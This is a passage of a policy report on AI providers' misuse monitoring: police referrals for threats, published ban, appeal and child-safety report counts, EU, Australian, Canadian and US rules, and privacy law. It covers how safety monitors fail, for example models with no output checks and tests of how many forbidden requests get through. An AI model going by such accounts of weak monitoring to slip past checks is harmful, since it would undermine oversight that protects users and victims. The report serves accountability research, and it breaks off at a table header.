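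These figures are invented, but they show why people who care equally about saving lives can favour very different rules. Someone who expects the police to prevent half of all attacks would set the threshold at about 0.2%, while someone who thinks a wrongful report does ten times the harm assumed here would set it at about 9%. A few publicised cases give almost no basis for estimating s or C. Telling the police may also not be enough, as Tarasoff was murdered after they had been told of the threat.

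### False alarms and people in crisis

Most people who mention killing someone to a chatbot are not going to do it. Fernandes warned that if an AI system's interpretation is enough to start an investigation, the police could investigate anyone. She wants safeguards that separate real threats from emotional outbursts, fantasies and deliberate provocation.

Fiction is especially difficult to assess. A rule that ignores anything presented as a story would protect crime writers, but it would also miss violent people who write stories. In August 2026, prosecutors in Massachusetts said that a 17-year-old charged with murdering his mother and younger brother had used ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, as CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026) reports. If they are right, the word "fantasy" alone was not a good reason to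 dismiss the conversation. But the case doesn't show that such stories are a useful warning sign, because nobody has counted the teenagers who wrote similar ones and hurt no one.

A police visit can itself be dangerous. The Brazilian farmer told ChatGPT that he was thinking of buying a gun and shooting at the police so that they would kill him. Sending armed officers to such a man could cause the death he described. Officers approached him as he left work and he did not resist, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). The Florida woman's arrest was also peaceful, but two arrests are too few to show that the risk is small.

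Companies also have an incentive to report too much. A provider may face lawsuits, a criminal investigation and public anger if it stays silent and a user kills someone, whereas most of the harm from reporting a harmless user falls on that user. Since Tumbler Ridge, reviewers have had an obvious reason to refer cases they are unsure about.

Users who know about police referrals may stop confiding in chatbots. This could do serious harm, because many users talk about suicide. If ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI's 0.15% estimate mentioned earlier would mean that 750,000 people talk to it about suicide each week. Some of them are probably angry at other people too, and may not know that OpenAI treats threats to others differently from threats to oneself. If they say nothing, ChatGPT can't direct them to a helpline, and OpenAI loses the warnings its referrals depend on.

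This effect is hard to measure because people who decide not to write something leave no conversation to count. Researchers could survey users about whether they hold back, and a provider could check whether conversations about distress become less common after a widely reported arrest. Either would be better evidence than the arrests, which involve only people who did not hold back.

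## Published counts of bans, appeals and child-safety reports

Bans number in the millions and referrals to the police in the hundreds. Anthropic has published its ban counts for four consecutive half-years. The table's first row comes from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), the second from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and the others from the January 2026 and July 2026 versions of that page. The last two columns are calculated from the other columns.

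| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

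### An eightfold rise in bans

Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and does not explain the increase on its page. The count could have risen without any growth in misuse, because it also depends on how many people use Claude, how well Anthropic's monitors work, how many accounts each banned person had, and what Anthropic bans people for.

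In 2025 the only grounds for bans that the page mentioned were violations of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026 it also mentioned the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. The count may therefore include users whose only violation was logging in from an unsupported country. The page already had this wider wording when it gave the figure of 1.45 million, and the wording has not changed since, so it might explain part of the rise from 690,000 to 1.45 million but not the jump to 11.4 million. Anthropic could still have started to enforce the regional limits much more strictly in 2026, which would raise the count without any change in the wording.

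Mass sign-ups by bots are another possible explanation for the increase in bans. Someone with a script can open thousands of accounts, and each one that Anthropic closes may count as a ban. But if the additional 10 million accounts were disposable ones that nobody wanted back, appeals should have fallen to about 0.5% of bans, assuming everyone else appealed at the same rate as before. They stayed at about 3.5%. Either many of the new bans affected people who wanted their accounts, or whoever ran the bulk accounts also appealed in bulk, which a reseller with paying customers has good reason to do. The copying networks described earlier explain little of the increase, since it would take about 1,850 networks the size of Moonshot's to account for it.

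Growth in users could account for much of the increase. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of platforms' CSAM reports, found that the number of reports rose over a decade largely because the number of social media accounts did. Outsiders can't make the same comparison for Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of Claude accounts. For the European Union, Anthropic states only that its average number of monthly users "falls well below" 45 million.

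Better detection can raise or lower a count. A new classifier may increase bans by finding misuse that previously went unnoticed, while a more precise one may reduce them by no longer flagging harmless users. Google's advertising business suspended 12.7 million advertiser accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*. Google attributes the latest drop to more accurate enforcement with Gemini. That may be right, but it can't be checked from the totals alone, because a company could also credit better detection for a rise.

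### What successful appeals can show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and 10.6% of appeals succeeded, overturning 42,000 bans. These figures don't show how many bans were mistakes, because only a small minority of banned users appealed. The overturned bans equal 0.37% of all bans, but using that as the error rate assumes that every unappealed ban was correct. If unappealed bans were mistaken as often as appeals succeeded, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

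Innocent people probably appeal more often than guilty ones, which would put the true number well below 1.2 million. But many innocent people won't appeal. Someone who used a free account twice a month may switch to another chatbot instead, and someone who never received a notice may not know about the ban. A company could also reduce its count of overturned bans by making the appeals form harder to find.

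The reviewers also make mistakes. They may reject a valid appeal because the user can't prove what they were doing, or reinstate a persuasive fraudster, so even 42,000 is not a firm minimum for wrongful bans.

The success rate for appeals more than tripled, from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic's monitors may have become less accurate as bans increased, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or a single faulty rule may have banned tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic then reinstated together. The page doesn't break down bans or appeals by reason, so any of these explanations could be right. It also doesn't specify whether the 42,000 successful appeals were all among the 398,000 or include some from the previous half-year.

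Social media offers only a rough benchmark. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports European Commission figures showing that online platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. Anthropic overturns a much smaller share of appealed bans. But the European figure includes decisions to remove content, and a platform risks less by restoring one post than by reopening the account of a suspected criminal. A low rate could also come from accurate bans or from reviewers who rarely change their minds.

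### Reports and pieces of content

Providers send child-safety reports to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Anthropic said it reported 421 pieces of content in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it published the number of reports instead of the number of pieces of content, and that figure was 15,079.

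According to OpenAI's notes on its figures, a single report can cover several images or videos, and the same image can lead to several reports if it appears in different accounts. OpenAI also files supplemental reports when it has more information about the worst cases, and includes them in its total. For these reasons, the increase in reports does not show that the problem tripled.

OpenAI publishes both the number of child-safety reports it sends and the number of pieces of content they cover. In the first half of 2024 it sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content, according to WIRED's *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). A year later it sent 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces. Reports increased 79-fold while content increased 23-fold, because the average number of pieces per report fell from about 3.4 to about 1.

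The amount of content Anthropic reported roughly tripled between the last two half-years if each of its reports covered about one piece of content, as OpenAI's now do. It rose about tenfold if each report covered 3.4 pieces, as OpenAI's did in early 2024.

Anthropic's detection methods changed as well. Until August 2025 its page mentioned only hash-matching. In January 2026 it added classifiers, and the newest figures show what each method contributed:

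| Anthropic's category, January to June 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Known images found by hash-matching | 12,614 |
| New images found by a classifier | 2,018 |
| Grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a minor | 193 |
| Sum of the categories | 14,825 |
| Published total | 15,079 |

The categories add up to 254 fewer reports than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. Supplemental reports are one possible reason. The classifier accounts for only about 13% of the reports, so it probably isn't the main cause of the growth since early 2025. Anthropic may have scanned more images, used longer lists of known images or had more users who uploaded them.

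### The million reports that Amazon withdrew

Amazon filed 1,120,171 CyberTipline reports in 2025, about 5% of all the reports NCMEC received that year. Nearly all of them, 1,098,047, came from scanning images and videos on the public web before using them to train AI models, and none of these concerned a person misusing an Amazon model. After a later human review, Amazon confirmed 4,376 of the training-data reports (0.4%) as CSAM and withdrew the other 1,093,671, which were false alarms.

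Many people had taken reports marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form as evidence of a large volume of AI-generated abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn explained how the misunderstanding arose in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, published in January 2026. The form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Some companies tick it for an image made by AI, others for a text prompt that asks for one, and Amazon had ticked it for material in training data. NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that box ticked in the first half of 2025, including 380,000 from Amazon. The New York Times described the total as an explosion of AI-produced material. Six months later, Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated images.

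NCMEC replied to Pfefferkorn that it was working on a more detailed form, but that companies decide what they put in it. Amazon's reports had included neither the file nor its hash. Amazon had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much rather than miss something, which NCMEC learned only in January 2026. A low threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, where a false positive only removes one harmless picture, but much less sense for reports that investigators have to handle.

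For the whole of 2025, NCMEC counted more than 1.5 million reports with a link to generative AI. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) divides them up:

| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM with an uploaded image and a text prompt | Over 30,000 |
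| Users altering CSAM files with AI tools, without a prompt | Over 145,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | Over 133,000 |

These rows add up to about 1.43 million, so the breakdown leaves out some 70,000 reports. The categories are also easy to confuse. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, a Google announcement (Brooks, 2026), refers to more than 182,000 reports "involving AI-generated content". That figure matches the sum of the three rows about users generating, possessing, trying to generate or altering material, so it would include attempts that a model refused, although no image resulted. In June 2026, US senator Jon Ossoff (2026) was still asking NCMEC to define what makes a report count as linked to generative AI.

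### Comparing companies

Anthropic and OpenAI publish counts of their CyberTipline reports for the same half-year. The other providers' figures cover different periods or include far more than AI. xAI's figure comes from a letter by its head of government affairs for the Americas (Fernández, 2026), and Meta's comes from the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

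| Company | Period | Reports to NCMEC | Services covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to June 2026 | 15,079 | Anthropic's own services |
| OpenAI | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | OpenAI's platforms |
| xAI | 1 January to 22 April 2026 | Over 127,000 | xAI |
| Google | 30 days to 10 August 2026 | About 53,000 | All of Google, including YouTube |
| Meta | 2025 | Nearly 11 million | Meta as a whole |

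OpenAI sent more than eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The two totals cover the same period and use the same unit, so they are a fair comparison of how much each company reported. They don't show how likely each company's users are to offend, because neither total comes with a number of users. The reports may also cover different things. ChatGPT can make images, but according to *Safety by Design*, a progress report from Thorn (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), Anthropic released no model that could do so between April 2024 and March 2025. If that is still true, Anthropic's reports mostly concern images that users uploaded, while OpenAI's can also concern what users tried to create.

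OpenAI's own totals are easier to compare with each other. The numbers of reports and pieces of content both rose by 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The increase could come from more users or better detection.

xAI's reports appear to have grown faster. The company sent over 135,000 in the whole of 2025, or about 370 a day, and about 1,130 a day in the first 16 weeks of 2026. But NCMEC had complained that the 2025 reports lacked details, and by 10 January xAI had sent reports for 28,255 users again with fuller information. Fernández doesn't state whether these count towards the 2026 total. If they do, part of the growth consists of old cases. The Senate committee says that xAI resubmitted all its past reports, which would mean nearly five reports per user, so a count of reports can greatly exceed the number of people behind them.

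Google and Meta's totals are of little use for judging AI misuse. Google's total, for example, combines reports about people who store illegal pictures in online photo albums with reports about people who ask Gemini to make them. Google has begun to tag files that are probably AI-generated, and about 11% of its reports in the 30-day period contained at least one tagged file. But it applies the tag "regardless of origin", so the user may have made the image with another company's model and only stored it with Google. Neither Google's total nor the 11% figure shows how many reports were about Gemini.

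Google also used its own automated systems to find 99.57% of the content it reported in late 2025. That figure is a share of what Google reported, so it doesn't measure recall and would be just as high if the systems had missed most of the abuse.

Google's company-wide page also gives the number of accounts it disabled or restricted over CSAM, which would be useful in other disclosures too. One set of figures, apparently from the first half of 2024, lists 599,046 reports, 2,829,178 pieces of content and 360,375 accounts. The number of accounts is the closest of the three to a count of offenders, though one person can have several accounts.

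Microsoft pointed to a document on its approach to AI and child abuse, part of its Digital Safety Content Report, instead of giving Thorn a figure for this comparison in its survey answers. Thorn did not audit any company's information.

The totals also don't show how useful the reports were. More than 90% of xAI's reports in 2025 at first contained too little about the user for investigators to act on. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names xAI, Amazon AI Services and Character Technologies, which ran the Character.AI companion chatbots, among the companies where most reports lacked enough information to work out where the offence had happened. NCMEC has complained that many companies boast about the number of reports they send without mentioning such gaps. In a letter to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2026) objected to NCMEC's description of its reporting.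 By August 2026 NCMEC considered the reports from all eight companies under investigation significantly better, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon now has people check what its web scans find before it reports anything, which could cut the number of reports from those scans by more than 99% and make the remaining ones more useful to the police.

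Counts of content have a similar weakness because they include duplicates. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and fewer than half were unique. One child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports over 20 years. A provider that blocked a single widely shared image could report it thousands of times without finding a new victim.

### Reports under the EU Digital Services Act

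Anthropic and OpenAI also publish moderation figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, using the same European Commission template. The figures are not directly comparable because the two companies' reports cover different periods and different kinds of service.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law. Anthropic says the reporting template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The report includes both what Anthropic's own systems detected and web addresses that its outside search provider blocked on Anthropic's instructions. Blocking an illegal website in search results protects Claude's users from other people's content and doesn't indicate that those users did anything wrong. The eight months also overlap two of the half-year periods in Anthropic's worldwide figures,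 so readers can't calculate from the report what share of the 1.45 million bans were in Europe.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers all of 2025 and five services: ChatGPT, its search function, the catalogue of customised chatbots known as GPTs, a forum for developers, and the first version of the Sora video generator. If OpenAI hides a customised chatbot and closes its maker's account, the report counts two actions for one piece of content. OpenAI also records warnings as suspensions, so the suspension count includes people who never lost access.

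Complaints from users appear under the category the complainant chose, even if reviewers found a different violation or none. A hundred complaints listed under fraud might therefore include few actual cases of it. OpenAI cautions that the data may not be comparable between services or periods. Its transparency page gives no worldwide total for bans or appeals, so there is no OpenAI figure to compare with Anthropic's 11.4 million.

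## What regulators require and what they can see

The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their European figures, but they publish most of their other counts voluntarily. Besides publication, some laws require AI providers to report certain material if they find it, others to monitor for misuse or act against it, and others to tell a regulator about serious incidents. A company can comply with a reporting law without looking for misuse, or with a monitoring law without telling the public anything.

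### Reporting what a provider finds

In the United States, section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires a provider that learns of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024, the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors. A large company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for the first offence and $1 million for later ones. But under the same section, a provider does not have to monitor its users or search for such material, so a company can legally choose never to scan and will then have little to report.

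The Fourth Amendment gives Congress a reason to leave the searching voluntary. It restricts searches by the government, but not searches a company carries out for its own purposes. If Congress ordered companies to scan, courts could treat them as agents of the government and throw out evidence the companies found without a warrant.

US law defines child pornography as a visual depiction, so a typed request for an abusive story may not trigger the duty to report. Australia's wider rules cover text and AI-generated material and require companion services to report both known and new material, according to *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

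Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A hosting service stores information for its users, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as one when the conversation is private.

### Watching for misuse and acting on it

China has the most direct rule. Under its interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law through its service must respond, for example by warning the user, limiting functions or ending the service. It must also keep the records and report to the authorities. The rule covers all illegal activity, which in China includes some political speech. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers should also screen prompts with keywords or classifiers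 and suspend a user who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As first passed, the Act applied to chatbots mainly where users could share the results with each other or where the chatbot searched the web, so it did not cover private conversations with a chatbot that had neither feature.

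Australia's Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law on 25 November 2026. Platforms will have to detect and reduce risks from harmful content and write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The companies covered include AI chatbot providers (Telecompaper, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*), and possible fines are in the billions of dollars (ABC News, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*).

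The British and Australian laws grew out of concern about social media, where the person at risk is usually someone who sees a harmful post. That model fits some misuse of AI poorly. A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam emails is not harmed by reading them, and his victims may never have used the chatbot.

### Publishing

OpenAI publishes its European report under Articles 15(1) and 24(1) of the Digital Services Act. These require periodic figures on content moderation, including government orders, notices and complaints from users, automated tools and human moderators. Article 15 also requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated tools. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring the quantities defined in the first section of this report, but the article doesn't specify which error rate a company has to give. A company could report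 the share of automated decisions it reversed on appeal, which doesn't measure how much misuse its tools missed.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and is more about users in crisis than about misuse. Operators must publish their protocols for responding to users' suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Like a count of bans, this figure will depend partly on how sensitive the operator's detector is.

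### Telling a regulator about serious incidents

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for the first report:

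| Type of incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident.

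These laws will reveal little about ordinary misuse. California's definition mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and an event counts as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A dating scam run through a chatbot would not qualify, and an attack that a monitor stopped in time generally wouldn't either. Regulators will therefore learn about some of the worst monitoring failures but rarely about the misuse that monitoring prevents.

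### Canada's proposal on threats

Canadian ministers began to discuss regulating chatbots after they learned what OpenAI had known about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The Logic reported that the government asked an expert panel whether AI companies should have to tell the authorities about imminent threats of violence.

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, says in Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that Canada could pass a law requiring AI companies to report threats, but that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Unpublished's *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* points out that a therapist judging a threat knows something of the patient's history and perhaps whether they can get a gun, while an AI company usually has only fragments of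 text. A legal duty to report would also add to companies' existing incentive to report too much, and the police would have to sort through the reports.

The same article points out that police in Tumbler Ridge already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, but that is also a reason to tell them what she wrote.

The government's response, Bill C-34, would require a new Digital Safety Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but it would not create a duty to report. Under the first-reading text from the Parliament of Canada, the guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI publishes because it does not mention imminence.

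Large chatbot services would also have to publish a safety plan that includes any criteria they have for notifying the police, the number of notifications and the name of each agency notified. The Commission would also receive the circumstances of the notifications, but the public version would have to leave them out.

Under the bill, companies need not search proactively for harmful content. But a chatbot must break off immediately when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and must direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. A provider can't do this without software that checks every conversation, so in practice the bill would require live monitoring for violence. The bill also exempts private messages between people on social media, but not private conversations with a chatbot.

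None of this is law yet. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The committee's main disputes are about an age limit for social media and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so the minister can largely decide which changes pass.

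### How regulators find things out

Regulators get most of their information from documents that companies write about themselves, such as risk assessments, safety plans and transparency reports. These are easy to collect, but the company chooses what evidence to include under any headings the law sets.

A regulator chooses the questions when it makes a compulsory request. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, eSafety can demand a single report or a regular series, seek penalties in court if a company does not comply, and publish a summary of the answers, according to its *Responses to transparency notices*.

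Some regulators can also test a system themselves. Ofcom can require a company to run a test or demonstrate its systems while Ofcom's staff watch remotely. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model, including through its API. Such an evaluation could measure how many forbidden requests get through, much as SecureBio's tests did, but not how many users make them, because the evaluators write the prompts.

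Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, wants regulators to have more of these powers. She argues in Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* that a company's policies and assurances are not enough to show whether its safeguards work.

Regulators get other information only after something has gone wrong, as happened in Canada. Complaints can come earlier, but outsiders seldom know about misuse that a monitor missed. Employees are more likely to know, and Bill C-34 would let them write to the Commission and have their identity kept secret.

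Few of these methods let a regulator see what users type. Canada's bill would let approved researchers request a company's data, but the list of available data excludes the content of chatbot conversations. The main exceptions are reports about individual suspects. NCMEC can receive the image and account details in a CyberTipline report, and Chinese authorities receive reports about users who break the law. These reports are not a random sample of traffic, so a regulator couldn't use them to estimate how common misuse is or how much of it the provider missed.

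### What four companion apps had to disclose

In October 2025, eSafety sent compulsory notices to the companies behind the AI companion apps Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi. It asked about the previous three months and published the results in March 2026. Voluntary reports tend to list the methods a company uses, but eSafety also asked which models each method covered and found some models that had no monitor.

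| Service | Models with no check of prompts for new child abuse material | Models with no check of outputs for it | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 0% | 0% | 37 |
| Chai | 22% | 11% | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | 44% | 89% | 0 |
| Nomi | 33% | 50% | 0 |

The percentages leave out models that eSafety considered irrelevant to the question, such as those that only turn text into speech. The remaining 11% of Chub AI's models fell into that group, so Chub AI checked no outputs. It relied instead on choosing models it believed were less likely to produce adult content. Where it did check prompts for new abuse material, it used only a list of forbidden words and phrases.

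The share of models that have a check can differ from the share of conversations that are checked, because one model may handle most of the traffic. Nomi, for example, had no check for pornography on the outputs of its main proprietary model.

The notices also showed what providers did after they flagged misuse. Nomi suspended users for seven days if they repeatedly asked for child abuse material, a penalty that eSafety considered inadequate. Neither Nomi nor Chai told eSafety that it reported such material to NCMEC or the police. Character.AI reported known images that users uploaded, but not new material that it detected in prompts. It banned or suspended users when its model produced such material, but not when they had only asked for it, so someone whose requests kept failing could keep trying.

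eSafety asked for the error rate of every tool as well. Chub AI had none, and Nomi had stopped recording some of its rates and did not know others. Chai answered "high", "medium" or "low". Character.AI replied that its methods did not produce an error rate, but that it measured precision and recall. Those are measures of error, and more useful than a single rate, yet eSafety's summary does not give their values.

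The companies had to answer eSafety's questions, but their answers could still be wrong, and eSafety did not test any of their claims. Its summary also gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that do not check outputs for self-harm, with 17% in one passage and 83% in another. The process still changed some of the services. Chub AI withdrew from Australia, and Nomi told eSafety that it had improved, or would improve, its detection of child abuse material.

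### Demands for one user's data

The police can also ask a provider about a particular person. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent before it gives US authorities the content of conversations, but it accepts a subpoena or court order for other information, such as account details (OpenAI, 2025). In an emergency that threatens someone's life, US law allows a provider to hand over data without any of these.

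In a preservation request, investigators ask a provider to keep a copy of someone's data while they get the legal papers needed to obtain it. In the US, the request lasts 90 days, and investigators can renew it for another 90. They cannot use it to get data the provider has already deleted or never stored.

The table shows how many requests the two companies received, with the number that led them to provide data in brackets. OpenAI's summary for 2026 does not include the bracketed number.

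| Company and half-year | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests for conversations are still rare but growing fast. OpenAI received 13 in the second half of 2024 and reports 11 times as many for the first half of 2026. More users, more crime involving ChatGPT, or more detectives who think of asking could each explain the rise.

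OpenAI provided data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. The others may not have met its standard for an emergency, or OpenAI may have had no matching account. The report's totals do not distinguish between these possibilities.

Anthropic also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. Its count of accounts can't be compared with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counts only accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic appears to count every account named in a request. Anthropic prefers governments to approach its business customers directly, which may keep some requests out of its total.

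These requests show little about how well a provider's monitors work, because the police usually have a suspect before they ask. Storing conversations to find misuse also creates a privacy risk, because the provider may later have to hand them over in an unrelated case.

### Scanning and privacy law

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act prevents governments from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor the information that users send or store. Providers can still scan for misuse voluntarily, but the scanning must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

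Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, including running a classifier on a prompt. It can usually claim a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, as long as users' rights don't outweigh it. The law is stricter about data on health, sex lives, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots. A private company may process data on criminal offences only if the law authorises it, and a provider's note that a user is probably planning a fraud might fall under that rule.

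The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision when the recipient relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, having an employee approve every ban that a classifier proposes might not be enough to comply.

Europe's best-known dispute over scanning is about messages between people. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of these messages, and in 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that let messaging companies search them voluntarily for CSAM. A conversation with a chatbot has only one human participant, so these rules probably don't cover it. It is less clear whether they apply when an AI assistant joins a group chat.

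People who favour scanning argue that it adds little intrusion, since the provider's computers have to process the prompts anyway and employees read only a tiny share of them. They also argue that a child in an abusive image has a stronger claim to privacy than the person uploading it, and may have no other way of being found. Without scanning, the American duty to report would produce very few reports.

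Opponents answer that flagging even a tiny share of a huge number of users affects many people, and that when misuse is rare, most of those flagged will have done nothing wrong. They also worry that governments will extend a scanning system once it exists. This is technically easy, since a provider can change what some classifiers detect by editing a written policy. China's rules already apply the same kind of screening to political speech.

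In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that a government could require automated analysis of everyone's phone and internet records only when it faced a serious threat to national security. Those records show who contacted whom and from where. The text of a conversation usually reveals more, which suggests that a general order to scan prompts would need an even stronger justification.

Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) states that the bill engages both freedom of expression and the right to be secure against unreasonable search. Under the second right, a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. By that test, what happens after a conversation is flagged matters as much as the scan itself. Interrupting a conversation without storing anything intrudes far less than reporting it to the police, so a legislature could justify requiring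 interruptions in many more cases than police reports.

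## What a transparency report should contain

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to count as misuse and how to count it. Even under the EU's rules, which give every company the same form, two companies can record the same event differently. Proposals for making transparency reports comparable first covered social media and later AI.

### Proposals and grades

In 2018, civil liberties groups and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles for social media companies. They asked each company to publish how many posts it removed and how many accounts it suspended, to tell users why, and to let them appeal. In 2021 they added the results of appeals, and the number of posts and accounts a company restored without an appeal because it noticed its own mistake. An AI provider could usefully publish that last figure, since many people who wrongly lose a chatbot account never appeal.

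The European Commission has written two templates for reports under the Digital Services Act, one for figures and one for explanations. Companies use the same headings but can count differently. OpenAI, for example, reports warnings as suspensions, so a company that left its warnings out would appear to suspend fewer people than OpenAI for the same conduct.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, called in 2023 for generative AI companies to publish reports on how people use their products and what harm results. In *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* (2024), Shahi, Conner and colleagues asked for more openness about enforcement, including in other companies' apps that use a model through its API. They expected most use of generative AI to come through such apps.

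*Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (Bernard, 2024) describes a fuller proposal from a team of mostly Stanford researchers. They wanted each developer to put its data in one place, organise it around clear questions and explain it to non-specialists, as social media companies already did to some extent. They also wanted outsiders to choose what the reports contain, all companies to use the same format, and each company to explain its calculations. Social media companies had done less of this, although comparing companies depends on it.

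*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, and the average score was about 41. Companies earned 69% of the points for their acceptable use policies, which set out what users may not do, but only 25% for data on usage. None gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model, which readers would need to turn a count of bans into a rate.

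The index is also lenient about enforcement figures. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) publishes each company's scores, and its *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the full point for its totals of bans, appeals and overturned bans. The researchers' sample answer was more detailed, describing a quarterly report that lists violations by category and the action taken. A company could also earn the point by stating that it did not enforce its policy.

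The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that companies' safety practices fell short of emerging standards such as the EU's code of practice. In evidence from November 2025, the institute listed eight misuse reports from OpenAI since February 2024, two from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Meta published regular reports about its social platforms but none about its most advanced AI models, and xAI had not said whether it would report on misuse. Only Anthropic's entry mentioned running totals of bans and appeals.

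### Eight fields

To compare one company's figure with another's, or with its own figure from a year earlier, a reader needs eight pieces of information.

| Field | What the provider should publish |
|---|---|
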